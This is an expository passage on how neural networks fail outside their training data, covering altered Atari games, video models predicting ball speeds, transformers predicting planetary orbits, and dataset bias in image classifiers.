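A3C is now an old method, but its successors have the same weakness. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced a tool that alters Atari games by changing values in the game's memory while it runs, at first with 50 variations on 16 games. Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used a much larger collection to test agents on changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder. An agent's failure on an easier game can't be blamed on added difficulty.

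Most of the agents had trained on 200 million frames of a single game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. The people in the study practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and the altered one for another 15. The table shows scores before and after the change for people and two of the agents, PPO and IMPALA.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
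|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the player | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

PPO scored 4 points in recoloured Breakout, barely more than the 1 point that random moves earn. The agent receives grey pixels, so a new colour changes only the brightness of its input. Colouring all the bricks red did not hurt its score (391 before, 413 after). On average, people did better after the change in 13 of the 15 games they played. IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel-based agents, but it still lost more than half its score in 10 of those 15 games.

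The Pong result is due to a shortcut. In the original game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good guide to the ball's height. Agents learn to rely on that position, and they miss the ball when the opponent stops moving. Common methods for highlighting the parts of the screen that affect an agent's choice don't reveal this reliance. For a PPO agent in Pong, they highlight the ball and both paddles, which are the objects a sensible player would watch.

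Agents fail in a different way in Kangaroo. The game's designers intended the player, a mother kangaroo, to climb to her child, but she also earns points by punching monkeys. Agents learn to score well by favoring the punching, and this policy is useless when the monkeys are removed.

The comparison with people needs several caveats. Between 128 and 160 people took part, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, and some games had only about eight players. Everyone played the altered game last, after more practice, and could keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The players had far fewer points to lose, since someone who scores 8 at Breakout can't drop by 387. In Pong, the PPO agent played about as well after its collapse as people did before the change. The players also brought a lifetime of other experience. Even so, a change that barely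 affected people's scores removed 99% of PPO's advantage over random play.

Changing an agent's input solves part of the problem. A PPO agent that received masks showing where the objects were, but not their colours, scored 259 in normal Breakout and 256 when the paddle and ball were red. But agents with object-based input also scored much lower after most changes to gameplay.

### Positions relative to the player

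A paper from October 2026 looks more closely at how an agent should receive its objects. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, gave two agents the same network and the same training, but different coordinates. One received the position of each object on the screen. The other received its position relative to the player, which in Breakout is the paddle. If $p_i$ is the position of an object and $p_0$ that of the player, then shifting the whole picture by $b$ changes nothing:

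$$(p_i + b) - (p_0 + b) = p_i - p_0$$

The next test shifted the picture by trimming its empty border, and the agents got no further training. In Breakout, the agent that worked from pixels fell from 205 points to 9, the agent with screen positions fell from 323 to 98, and the agent with relative positions fell from 330 to 309. Across ten games, the pixel agent lost 88% of its score, the agent with screen positions lost half, and the agent with relative positions lost about 1%.

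The pixel agent's convolutional layers gave it little protection against the shift, even though every object on the screen had the same shape and the same neighbours as before. Relative coordinates work because they remove the one thing that changed, but the designers have to know in advance what that will be and choose the right reference point. In a simulated game of tag, an agent given positions relative to itself made 22.4 catches per game, but only 0.7 when given positions relative to an irrelevant moving object. Relative coordinates can also lower performance. In ordinary Pong, the agent that used them scored 13, against 18 for its counterpart with screen positions, perhaps because absolute position matters more in that game.

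On the same paper's own selection of ten HackAtari variations, the pixel agent lost only 7% of its score, an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. It kept 185 of its 205 points in Breakout when gravity acted on the ball, and all 17 of its points in Pong when the opponent was invisible. An invisible opponent may do less harm than a motionless one because it removes the cue instead of making it misleading. The 2025 claim that agents systematically fail on simpler games is therefore too strong, since the results depend a good deal on which changes are chosen. However, *JAXtari* (2026), published in the same month, still lists failure after small changes among the central problems of reinforcement learning.

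The average conceals the results for Ms. Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase them. In a new maze, the pixel agent's score fell from 3,907 points to 466, and the score of the agent with relative positions fell from 2,449 to 214. People in the 2025 study did worst in this game, losing about a third of their points when the maze changed. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the players may have been tired, or may have settled on a safe route through the first maze that didn't work in the second.

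## Networks that predict moving balls and planets

The isolated child swings late at a fast pitch, even though the child can see how fast the ball is moving. Researchers can look for the same mistake in a network that only predicts motion. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained networks on videos of balls moving at moderate speeds, then had them continue videos of faster and slower balls from the opening frames. The networks had no score to maximise.

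Each film has 32 small frames from a simulator that follows the laws of mechanics exactly. In the simplest films, one ball moves sideways at constant speed. Others show two balls colliding, or a ball thrown sideways and falling. The network receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out each ball's speed, and generates the rest. It is a diffusion model, a common type of video generator. During training, the computer adds random noise to films and the network learns to remove it, so it can later turn pure noise into a film that fits the opening frames.

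The training balls moved at speeds between 1 and 4 units. The out-of-distribution tests used speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6, unfamiliar ball sizes, or both. The error is the average gap between the speed $v$ in the generated film and the correct speed $\hat{v}$, over $N$ balls and the set $T$ of usable frames:

$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\big|v_t^i-\hat{v}_t^i\big|$$

Measuring speeds from the pixels gives an error of 0.010 even in a perfect film. For a single ball at constant speed, a network with 310 million weights, trained on 3 million films, had an error of 0.012 within the trained range and 0.427 outside it. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a network with about 90 million weights, that error was 0.433 with 30,000 films, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A network with 456 million weights did no better.

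An average error of 0.427 is only about 8% of a speed of 5, so the predicted motion was not random. But the task is very easy. As in Marcus's digit-copying task, the network only has to reproduce something from its input, in this case the speed shown in the opening frames, so its error is a failure to reuse a skill. In the collision films, supplying the starting state as numbers as well as pictures slightly increased the errors outside the training range.

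### Copying the nearest example

Like the sine-wave networks, these networks were much better at interpolation than extrapolation. Kang and colleagues trained some of them on speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, with nothing in between. Given a ball at a speed in the gap, these networks tended to speed it up or slow it down until it resembled the training films. The problem mostly disappeared when the researchers narrowed the gap, or added back some of the missing speeds without increasing the number of films. In collisions too, errors were small for untrained pairs of speeds that lay among the trained pairs, but large for pairs beyond them.

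Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. In another test, they trained networks on balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4 and tested them on speeds of 1 to 2.5. When every training ball moved to the right, the networks predicted that the slow test balls would move too fast. When half the training films were mirror images, the networks sometimes predicted that a slow ball moving right would turn around and move left.

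The reversals are odd because a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. If the network was copying its nearest training example, that example must have been nearest by some measure other than velocity.

The researchers tested which features decide the match by putting them in conflict. They trained a network on red balls and blue squares, then gave it the opening frames of films showing a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the network turned the blue ball into a blue square or the red square into a red ball, so colour took priority over shape. Comparing the other features in pairs gave a priority order of colour, size, speed, then shape. For example, a network trained on slow red balls and fast blue ones kept a slow blue ball blue but made it much faster.

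This order probably reflects how the network's error is measured. Changing a ball's colour alters nearly every pixel in it, whereas turning it into a square alters only the corners. When Kang and colleagues replaced the square with a ring, which differs from a ball in many more pixels, the network sometimes changed the shape, as before, and sometimes the colour. The preference is also weaker than the order suggests. When size and speed varied continuously, the network usually kept both, even in combinations it had not trained on.

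### More varied films

More variety helped a great deal when the test required new combinations of familiar things. Kang and colleagues used more complicated films for this test, in which objects such as balls, bars and jars fall and collide. Each film contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object. Of the 70 possible selections, ten never appeared in training. Ten people judged, on first impression, whether the generated films obeyed the laws of physics.

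When the network had trained on 6 selections, 67% of its films with new selections looked wrong. That fell to 18% with 30 selections and 10% with 60. For a smaller network trained on the same 60, the figure was 24%. The number of films grew along with the number of selections, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Looking plausible is also an easier standard to meet than predicting accurately. Some outcomes can't be predicted from the pictures because they depend on differences too small to see, such as whether a ball just fits through a gap.

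If the isolated-child comparison holds, a network with broader earlier training should handle unfamiliar speeds better. Kang and colleagues tested this with Stable Video Diffusion, a public model already trained on internet video. After further training on the single-ball films, its error was 0.051 within the trained range and 0.908 outside it, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for a network trained from scratch. They attribute the larger errors to the difference between internet footage and their bare simulated scenes. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that earlier experience has to be relevant as well as broad.

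Other researchers are more optimistic about broad training. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says that Veo-3, a commercial video generator, makes videos of a basketball bouncing downstairs that respect gravity and momentum. But nobody outside the company can check how many bouncing balls Veo-3 trained on, and Kang and colleagues trained most of their networks from scratch to avoid this problem. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out another problem, which is that a model may make an apple fall because the written prompt mentioned falling. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that video models capture regularities such as objects falling downward but do not treat physical laws as binding. It leaves open whether passive watching can be enough or whether a learner must also act on the world, as the isolated child can.

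### Continuing an orbit without a force

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This was enough to predict where a planet would be, but it didn't explain why. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law that also covers much else:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

$F$ is the pull between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the pull to a quarter.

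A predictor can get orbits exactly right without this law. Suppose a planet's distance from the sun varies between 1 and 3, in units where the force on it is $1/r^2$, and an astronomer records its position exactly 100 times per orbit. From the second orbit on, copying the position from 100 recordings earlier gives the right answer every time, without using masses, distances or forces.

Now suppose the predictor has to learn how force varies with distance from two examples, a force of 1 at distance 1 and 0.25 at distance 2. Its copying rule doesn't favour an inverse square over any other curve. If it fits a straight line, it will predict a force of −0.5 at distance 3, where the correct value is 0.11. The negative force would push the planet away from the sun.

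Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a real network is in this position. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict planets' next positions from their earlier ones. It had 109 million weights and trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

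### The inductive-bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested what the transformer would do with a small amount of new information. Their test, the inductive-bias probe, first requires choosing a state, meaning the quantities that a learner who understood the physics would use. In Newtonian mechanics, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.

They then made up 100 small datasets. Each contained 100 orbits labelled with a number, and within a dataset a single randomly chosen linear formula turned the state into the label. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset, that is, they continued its training on the new examples. All 100 copies then made predictions for the same new orbits. For two orbits $x_i$ and $x_j$, the probe measures how closely the predictions agree across the datasets $D$:

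$$I(x_i,x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(m_D(x_i)-m_D(x_j))^2\big]$$

Here $m_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$. A value near zero means the copies treat the two orbits alike. Whatever the formula, two planets should get nearly the same label if their states are nearly the same, but usually not if their states are very different. Vafa and colleagues compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

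The probe tests whether the transformer generalises as the physics would suggest. It doesn't judge any single prediction right or wrong, because many formulas can fit the same 100 examples. The transformer did not generalise this way, as its copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

An obvious objection to the main version of this test is that no learner could recover a planet's mass from its positions. In the simulation, planets do not pull on each other and the sun hardly moves, so doubling a planet's mass doubles the force but leaves the orbit unchanged. Vafa and colleagues partly answer this with a second experiment on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the masses do affect the motion. They also gave the transformer two labelled moments from each orbit so that it could pick up anything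 that stays constant, but it still did badly.

### The laws recovered from the transformer

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force. They gave it the true force at 1% of the recorded moments in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that matches a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five samples of predictions, which they call galaxies.

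| Sample | Formula the search found for the force |
|---|---|
| True law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| Galaxy 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. With an oracle's predictions, the same search found the inverse-square law every time. But the oracle received the masses and distances directly, so its success shows only that the labels are sufficient for a learner that already has the right quantities.

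The table is good evidence that the transformer did not learn Newton's law, but much weaker evidence about what it learned instead. Vafa and colleagues take it to show that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each galaxy, which seems too strong. All five samples come from the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function, so five unrelated formulas can't all describe it. A search that has to fit poor predictions with sines, cosines and exponentials will probably return a different odd formula each time.

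In their experiments with the board game Othello, a network that had learned to predict moves often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept roughly the information that the prediction task required. A transformer pretrained on Othello moves and then fine-tuned to judge which player had more pieces was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that pretraining. So narrow training did help with an adjacent task, although the network had not learned the full state of the game.

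### Two positions or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue that the orbit experiment handicapped the transformer. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own set of random starting numbers, so before training, neighbouring bins were no more alike than bins far apart. In the trained network, the best linear readout of the bins accounted for only 86% of the variation in true position, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on the square of distance, so a network that represents distance inaccurately is unlikely to find the law.

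To fix this, they entered the positions as ordinary numbers, but small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding a little random noise to the positions during training prevented this, and the network then predicted orbits better than one with bins. It still did not learn Newton's law, but something closer to Kepler's ellipses.

The last change was to shorten the network's memory. For small time steps $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give the next position from only the two before it:

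$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

$M$ is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. In these simulations $GM$ was 1 and $\Delta t$ was 0.2, so gravity shifts the next position by 0.04 at distance 1 and by 0.01 at distance 2. A network that receives only two positions has to compute something like this correction, but one that receives 100 can instead fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

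The results matched this reasoning. When the network received two positions, a linear readout of its internal activity accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the force and about 90% of the variation in the dimensions of the ellipse. With 100 positions, the figures were about 90% for the force and 99.8% for the ellipse.

The network that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because a curve fitted through many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing by prediction error would therefore have picked this Keplerian network over the Newtonian one. That would have been the right choice within the training distribution, where every orbit is an ellipse.

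This suggests that the failure comes much more from inductive bias than from poor data. But the evidence for a Newtonian network is limited. Every simulated sun had the same mass, which makes the force easier to compute than in the original experiment. Researchers can also read out information that the network would not use in a new task, which is the reason Vafa and colleagues give for testing behaviour instead. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network should cope better with situations unlike its training.

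The short memory also works because the designers already knew that two positions are enough. Vafa and colleagues cite a stronger case of built-in knowledge. Lemos and colleagues (2023) recovered the law of gravity from orbits using a network that already contained Newton's laws of motion.

### A network with objects built in

PLATO, a system from 2022, has a more general kind of structure built in, drawn from psychologists' accounts of how infants make sense of moving things. It gives each object its own short code, rather than coding each frame as a whole. It then follows the object from frame to frame and predicts the object's next code from its past and from the objects around it.

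The test also comes from infant research. Babies of two and a half months look longer when an object vanishes behind one screen and reappears from behind another without crossing the gap. PLATO's designers used the size of its prediction error as the measure of surprise. They made impossible films by splicing together pieces of possible ones, so that both kinds contained the same frames and even the same pairs of neighbouring frames. PLATO passed a test if its prediction error was larger for the impossible films, so guessing would score 50%. The comparison network used a single code for the whole scene, as large as all of PLATO's object codes combined.

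| Principle | PLATO | Single code for the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Objects move along continuous paths | 89% | 71% |
| Moving objects change direction only as inertia allows | 73% | 69% |
| Solid objects do not pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Objects do not vanish | 68% | 51% |
| Objects keep properties such as shape | 66% | 49% |

These figures come from training on 300,000 synthetic films, but 50,000, or 28 hours of viewing, were enough for an average of 75%. Without any training on motion, PLATO showed no surprise at impossible events, so its built-in structure alone did not supply the principles. PLATO also passed another research group's tests, which used shapes it had never trained on, such as rabbits and bowling pins, without further training.

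Unlike a baby, PLATO received simulator data that identified each object's pixels and tracked each object from one frame to the next. Yale Scientific called it far from an accurate model of how children learn physics. PLATO's test is also easier than those for the balls and planets, because a system can detect that a ball's disappearance is unexpected without being able to predict how far a fast ball will travel. Nobody tested PLATO on speeds outside its training range.

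The psychologist Susan Hespos, who wrote an editorial on the study, told Scientific American that learning from experience goes far, "But only so far." Its limits seem to depend on how much the test differs from the training. In preliminary experiments with training films that closely resembled the test films, PLATO's advantage over the network without objects was considerably smaller.

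## Image classifiers and the bias in their photographs

A researcher can simulate balls at any speed, but photographs depend on where people happened to point their cameras. An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture a label such as "cow" or "car". It usually learns from photographs that people have labelled. These photographs may omit things, such as cows seen from above. They may also pair things that don't always occur together, as when nearly every cow stands on grass.

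Any collection of photographs has to leave some images out. *Probing the Effect of Selection Bias on Generalization* (Tsotsos and Luo, 2021) cites an estimate that there are at least $5^{36}$ discernible images, or about 15 million billion billion, while ImageNet, one of the best-known collections, held about 14 million pictures in 2010. Spurious links are easier to avoid than omissions but harder to notice, because a classifier that relies on them can get very good scores.

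### Cows on grass

Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of cows, 95 on grass and 5 on sand, and 100 pictures of camels, 95 on sand and 5 on grass. A small classifier receives two cues from each picture. The background cue shows whether the ground is grass or sand, and it is always correct. The shape cue indicates whether the animal looks like a cow or a camel, and it is correct for 90% of the pictures on either background, because some animals are half hidden or facing away.

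Going by shape alone gives the right answer 90% of the time, and going by background alone gives it 95% of the time. A classifier can also combine the cues, weighting each by its reliability. For an animal that looks like a cow and stands on sand, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{cow})}{P(\text{camel})} = \frac{90}{10}\times\frac{5}{95} \approx 0.47$$

That makes the probability of a cow about 32%, so the classifier labels the photograph "camel". The background determines the label whenever it and the shape indicate different animals, so the combined classifier gives the same labels as one that ignores shape. Gradient descent leads to this weighting because no other use of the two cues has a lower average loss.

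The classifier is right about 95% of new photographs from the same source. It is wrong about every cow on a beach, whereas a classifier that used only shape would still be right about 90% of them. The background is a shortcut, but it is also the best rule these photographs support, and a person who had only these two cues and these 200 pictures should use it too.

If the photographer instead takes half the pictures of each animal on grass and half on sand, the second fraction becomes 50/50 and the background no longer affects the classification. The classifier is then right 90% of the time on either kind of ground. But its score on new pictures from the same source as its training pictures has fallen from 95% to 90%, so comparing the two collections by that score alone would favor the biased one.

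A real network has to find its own cues, and it may learn to recognize shape more reliably than this. With a perfect shape cue, the five cows on sand would keep adding to the loss until the network used shape. If all 100 cows stood on grass and all 100 camels on sand, both rules would fit every picture, and the choice between them would depend on inductive bias, as it did for Marcus's even numbers.

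### The tank detector and better-documented cases

People often illustrate shortcuts with a story about an army's tank detector that probably never happened, according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many versions of it. In one version, the army trained a network to find tanks in photographs. The network worked perfectly on the researchers' pictures but failed on new ones, because all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and it had learned to recognise the weather. In some other versions the tanks stood in sunshine, and in others the network had learned the time of day or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. No version can be traced to a report of the experiment.

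The story probably began with a question at a talk. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague built a neural network that looked for tanks in aerial photographs. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that, at a talk about half a century earlier, he had suggested that a tank-finding network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The essay speculates that the talk was about Kanal's project, and that people who repeated Fredkin's suggestion turned it into a finding. Kanal remembered the project as a success, after which the Army classified the reports. An early report from the project describes a processing step that removes overall brightness.

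A similar story concerns a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. That classifier did exist, but Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it to make this mistake in 2016. They wanted to see whether people who were shown explanations of its answers would spot the problem, and almost all of them did.

Shortcuts also occur by accident in real photograph collections. The same essay reports that Lapuschkin and colleagues found in 2019 that an older type of classifier recognised horses by the copyright watermark on their photographs. A convolutional network trained on the same collection used the horse itself, although it may have relied on the sky to recognise aeroplanes. So the type of classifier affected which shortcuts it learned.

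Model and Shamir tested for false background cues more systematically in 2015. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes how they cut a small, seemingly blank piece of background from each picture in several standard collections and used these pieces to detect and compare bias. The pieces contain no part of the object, so a classifier that can name the object from one must be using something about how the picture was taken. This shows that a usable cue exists, but not that a classifier given the whole picture would rely on it.

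### Guessing which collection a picture came from

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to identify which of twelve image collections a picture came from, a game they called "Name That Dataset". The collections included ImageNet, Caltech 101 and PASCAL 2007. If each were a fair sample of the visible world, the classifier would be right only one time in twelve, but it did much better. Torralba and Efros attributed this to differences in the scenes, the photographic style and the framing of objects.

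They also measured how much these differences affect object recognition. A car classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57% on ImageNet's cars and 36% on PASCAL's. The score fell by more than a third, but the classifier had evidently learned something about cars that applied to both collections.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of guessing which collection a picture came from, using modern networks and much larger collections. Their main test used YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. After training on a million pictures from each, a network identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, where guessing would give 33.3%. A tiny network with 7,000 weights identified 72.4%. Accuracy was above 80% for 16 of the 20 possible combinations of three collections out of six.

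Liu and He also ran a control in which they drew three made-up collections at random from YFCC alone. A network could memorise which collection each picture belonged to if there weren't too many pictures, but it did no better than chance on new ones. Its success with the real collections therefore reflects actual differences between them.

People found the game hard. Twenty researchers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, even though they could look through the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked. They mentioned clues such as white backgrounds in DataComp. The network must have been using differences that people hardly notice. A person and a network could therefore learn different things from the same photographs, which is a problem for the comparison with an isolated child.

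To see whether the differences affect other tasks, Liu and He trained networks to recognise when two altered images come from the same original picture. They trained one network on each of the six collections, and on each collection, the network trained on it had the lowest loss. On DataComp's pictures, the loss was 1.772 for the network trained on DataComp and 2.668 for the one trained on YFCC. Another network, trained on an equal mixture of the six with the same total number of pictures, had the lowest average loss across them.

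### Picture size as a cue

It is less clear what the networks use to tell the collections apart. Liu and He suspected trivial differences, such as file compression, and tried to remove them by adding noise, blurring the pictures, changing their colours or shrinking them. Accuracy fell to between 68.4% and 81.1%, depending on the change, and they concluded that the networks were not relying mainly on trivial differences.

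Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, disagree. They noticed that picture sizes differ between the collections. DataComp has many pictures around 100 pixels across, while CC has many around 640. Networks usually need inputs of a fixed size, so the computer first resizes every picture, which leaves faint traces of its original size.

Researchers trained their own classifiers to identify which dataset a picture came from, then tested them on meaningless computer-generated textures. One classifier assigned 808 of 1,000 textures made at 100 pixels to DataComp, and 510 of 1,000 made at 640 pixels to CC. In another test, they trained a network on the difference between each picture and a resized copy, which was mostly the damage done by resizing. That network was 88.5% accurate, compared with 84.2% for the same kind of network trained on the pictures themselves.

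This is strong evidence that traces of size are enough to identify which collection a picture came from. Saleknia and Sabokrou go further and argue that the collections hardly differ in content. They used DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million pictures without labels, to sort the pictures into three groups by content. The groups matched the collections for only 47% of the pictures, against 33.3% by chance.

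The sorting test can easily miss differences in content. If it separates the pictures into people, landscapes and products, those groups will match the collections poorly even if the collections contain the three subjects in quite different proportions. A simple classifier trained on DINOv2's description of each picture identified the right collection 66.9% of the time. Unless those descriptions retain traces of size, the collections differ in content more than the sorting suggests.

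According to the tank essay, something like the tank story is unlikely today because engineers routinely crop, brighten and recolour pictures during training (data augmentation) and usually start from a network pretrained on a large and varied collection. Saleknia and Sabokrou's classifiers had both advantages, with augmentation that included random cropping, colour changes and blur, but they still used picture size. Augmentation protects against the cues engineers think of. However, any difference between collections helps a classifier in the game, whereas a classifier of cows and camels would gain nothing from picture size unless the cow and camel pictures differed in size.

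### A limit on the error in a new place

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied learners that train on one distribution and then work on another. One form of their result, which Tian (2024) gives in *Lecture 2*, a set of university slides, puts an upper limit on the learner's error in the new place. In the notation used earlier, with $P$ for the training distribution and $Q$ for the new one, it is

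$$R_Q(\hat h) \le \min_{h\in H} R_P(h) + 2C\sqrt{\frac{VC(H)}{n}} + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big|f_P(x)-f_Q(x)\big| + d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

Here $\hat h$ is the rule the learner picked because it fitted the training examples best, and $H$ is the set of rules it could have picked. The limit holds with high probability, and it has four parts:

- $\min R_P(h)$ is the lowest error that any rule in $H$ has on the training distribution.
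- The square root allows for bad luck in the choice of examples. $n$ is the number of examples, $C$ is a constant, and $VC(H)$ measures how flexible the rules are. It is the largest number of inputs that rules in $H$ can label in every possible way.
- The third term measures how often the right answers differ, where $f_P$ and $f_Q$ give the right label in the old and new place. If a cow counts as a cow in both, this is zero.
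- $d_{TV}(P,Q)$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of pictures. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

More training examples reduce only the square-root term. By the same reasoning, any single rule's error under $Q$ is at most its error under $P$ plus the last two terms.

The limit is accurate in the cow example if the change is small. Suppose that in a new collection, 85% of each animal's pictures show its usual background instead of 95%, and nothing else differs. Animals on the unusual background make up 5% of the old pictures and 15% of the new ones, so the total variation distance is 0.10. The background rule's error was 5%, so its new error can be at most 15%, and its actual new error is 15%.

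But the limit is useless for the beach full of cows. Cows on sand were 5 of the 200 training pictures, or 2.5%, and are now 100%, so the distance is 0.975. The limit is 102.5% for the background rule and 107.5% for the shape rule, while their actual errors are 100% and 10%. The formula gives the better rule a slightly worse guarantee because it doesn't account for what a rule relies on, so it can't be used to predict whether a learner's inductive bias will lead it to a shortcut.

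The total variation distance is also hard to apply to real photographs. "Name That Dataset" gives a rough idea of its size, because two collections are easy to tell apart only if they are far apart by this measure. An accuracy of 84.7% on three collections means that the average distance between pairs is at least 0.77. The formula therefore allows the error to rise by 77 percentage points or more, but the car classifier lost 21 points when it moved from ImageNet to PASCAL. The distance counts every difference between collections, including traces of picture size that may be irrelevant to recognising a car.

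Calculating the distance exactly requires knowing both distributions. Madan (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, recalls his adviser asking how anyone could describe the distribution of all possible pictures of dogs. He adds that results for simple, fully known distributions are hard to extend to cases like an object seen from a new angle. He therefore generated pictures with computer graphics, so that he could control exactly what changed between training and test.

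### Leaving out one kind of toy brick

Tsotsos and Luo also chose a setting small enough to describe completely, but they worked through it as a thought experiment. A network uses a camera above a conveyor belt to sort LEGO bricks according to customers' orders, such as yellow bricks with fewer than six studs. There are 6,800 different bricks, counting colours separately. Each can rest in three poses on average and point in any of 72 directions, which makes 1,468,800 possible pictures.

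They assume that a network trained on all of these pictures makes fewer than 18 errors per million, the rate at which newly made bricks fail LEGO's standards. They then imagine leaving something out, retraining the network and testing it on everything. The errors below are their estimates.

| Missing from training | Estimated error | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue or yellow | 16.7% | One brick in six has that colour, and no mixture of the others produces it |
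| One size | 1.9% | The network gets every brick of that size wrong |
| One direction on the belt | No increase | Rotated copies of other pictures fill the gap |
| One resting pose | 12% | 132 of about 1,130 types have no similar brick to generalise from |
| One class of shape | 0.6% | The network gets the smallest class wrong |

The figure for shape is wrong because of a multiplication error. With three poses per brick, as in the rest of the thought experiment, it should be about 1.9%. The correction hardly affects the argument, since both figures are hundreds of times larger than the factory allows.

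Tsotsos and Luo conclude that how well a network generalises depends on how well its training data represent each way the bricks vary, and that whether this is good enough depends on how much error the job allows. A classifier that is right 98% of the time may be excellent for organising holiday photographs but useless in this factory. They also conclude that a network may be unable to recover some features, such as a colour or a three-dimensional pose, if its training data lack them.

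The argument about poses is convincing. Rotating a picture of a brick never reveals its underside, so if the brick has an unusual shape, the picture may lack the information needed to work it out. The isolated child who has never heard the rules of baseball is in the same position, and a better learner would still lack the missing information.

The argument about colours is much weaker. It treats yellow as a primary colour and green as a mixture of blue and yellow, which is true of paint. But a camera records amounts of red, green and blue light, so in a photograph's data yellow is a mixture and green isn't. Tsotsos and Luo accept that coding colour differently might change the result. Any missing colour, including green, is also likely to cause trouble for a simpler reason. If "green" is never the right answer in training, every training step pushes that output towards zero, as it did for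 the last digit in Marcus's networks.

### Same or different

In tests of whether two shapes are the same, the pictures are black outlines on a white square, with no grass, sand or sky. The right answer depends only on how one shape compares with the other. Even so, the networks Ricci's group tested did worse when the shapes changed in size or spacing, and the 50-layer network still had to be tested on unfamiliar images.

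Nautilus reports that in a 2021 follow-up study, Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol trained four convolutional networks, including some from the 50-layer study, on several versions of the task. Small changes to the drawings, such as making the outlines two pixels thick instead of one, often reduced accuracy from nearly perfect to barely above chance. High accuracy on the original images was therefore weak evidence that a network could compare shapes in general.

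The thickness of the outlines is a training bias, like the constant ball speed in the swing-timing machine. Varying the thickness would probably help with that change, but Puebla doubts that it would solve the larger problem. He and Chaz Firestone, who studies vision at Johns Hopkins University, think that convolutional networks lack an ability they cannot gain from more data. Christina Funke, one of the researchers behind the 50-layer result, agrees that these networks had not learned the general concept, but warns against concluding that no deep convolutional network can. Adam Santoro of the AI company DeepMind similarly argues that a network can in principle approximate any function, so researchers need to find the conditions under which it learns the right one.

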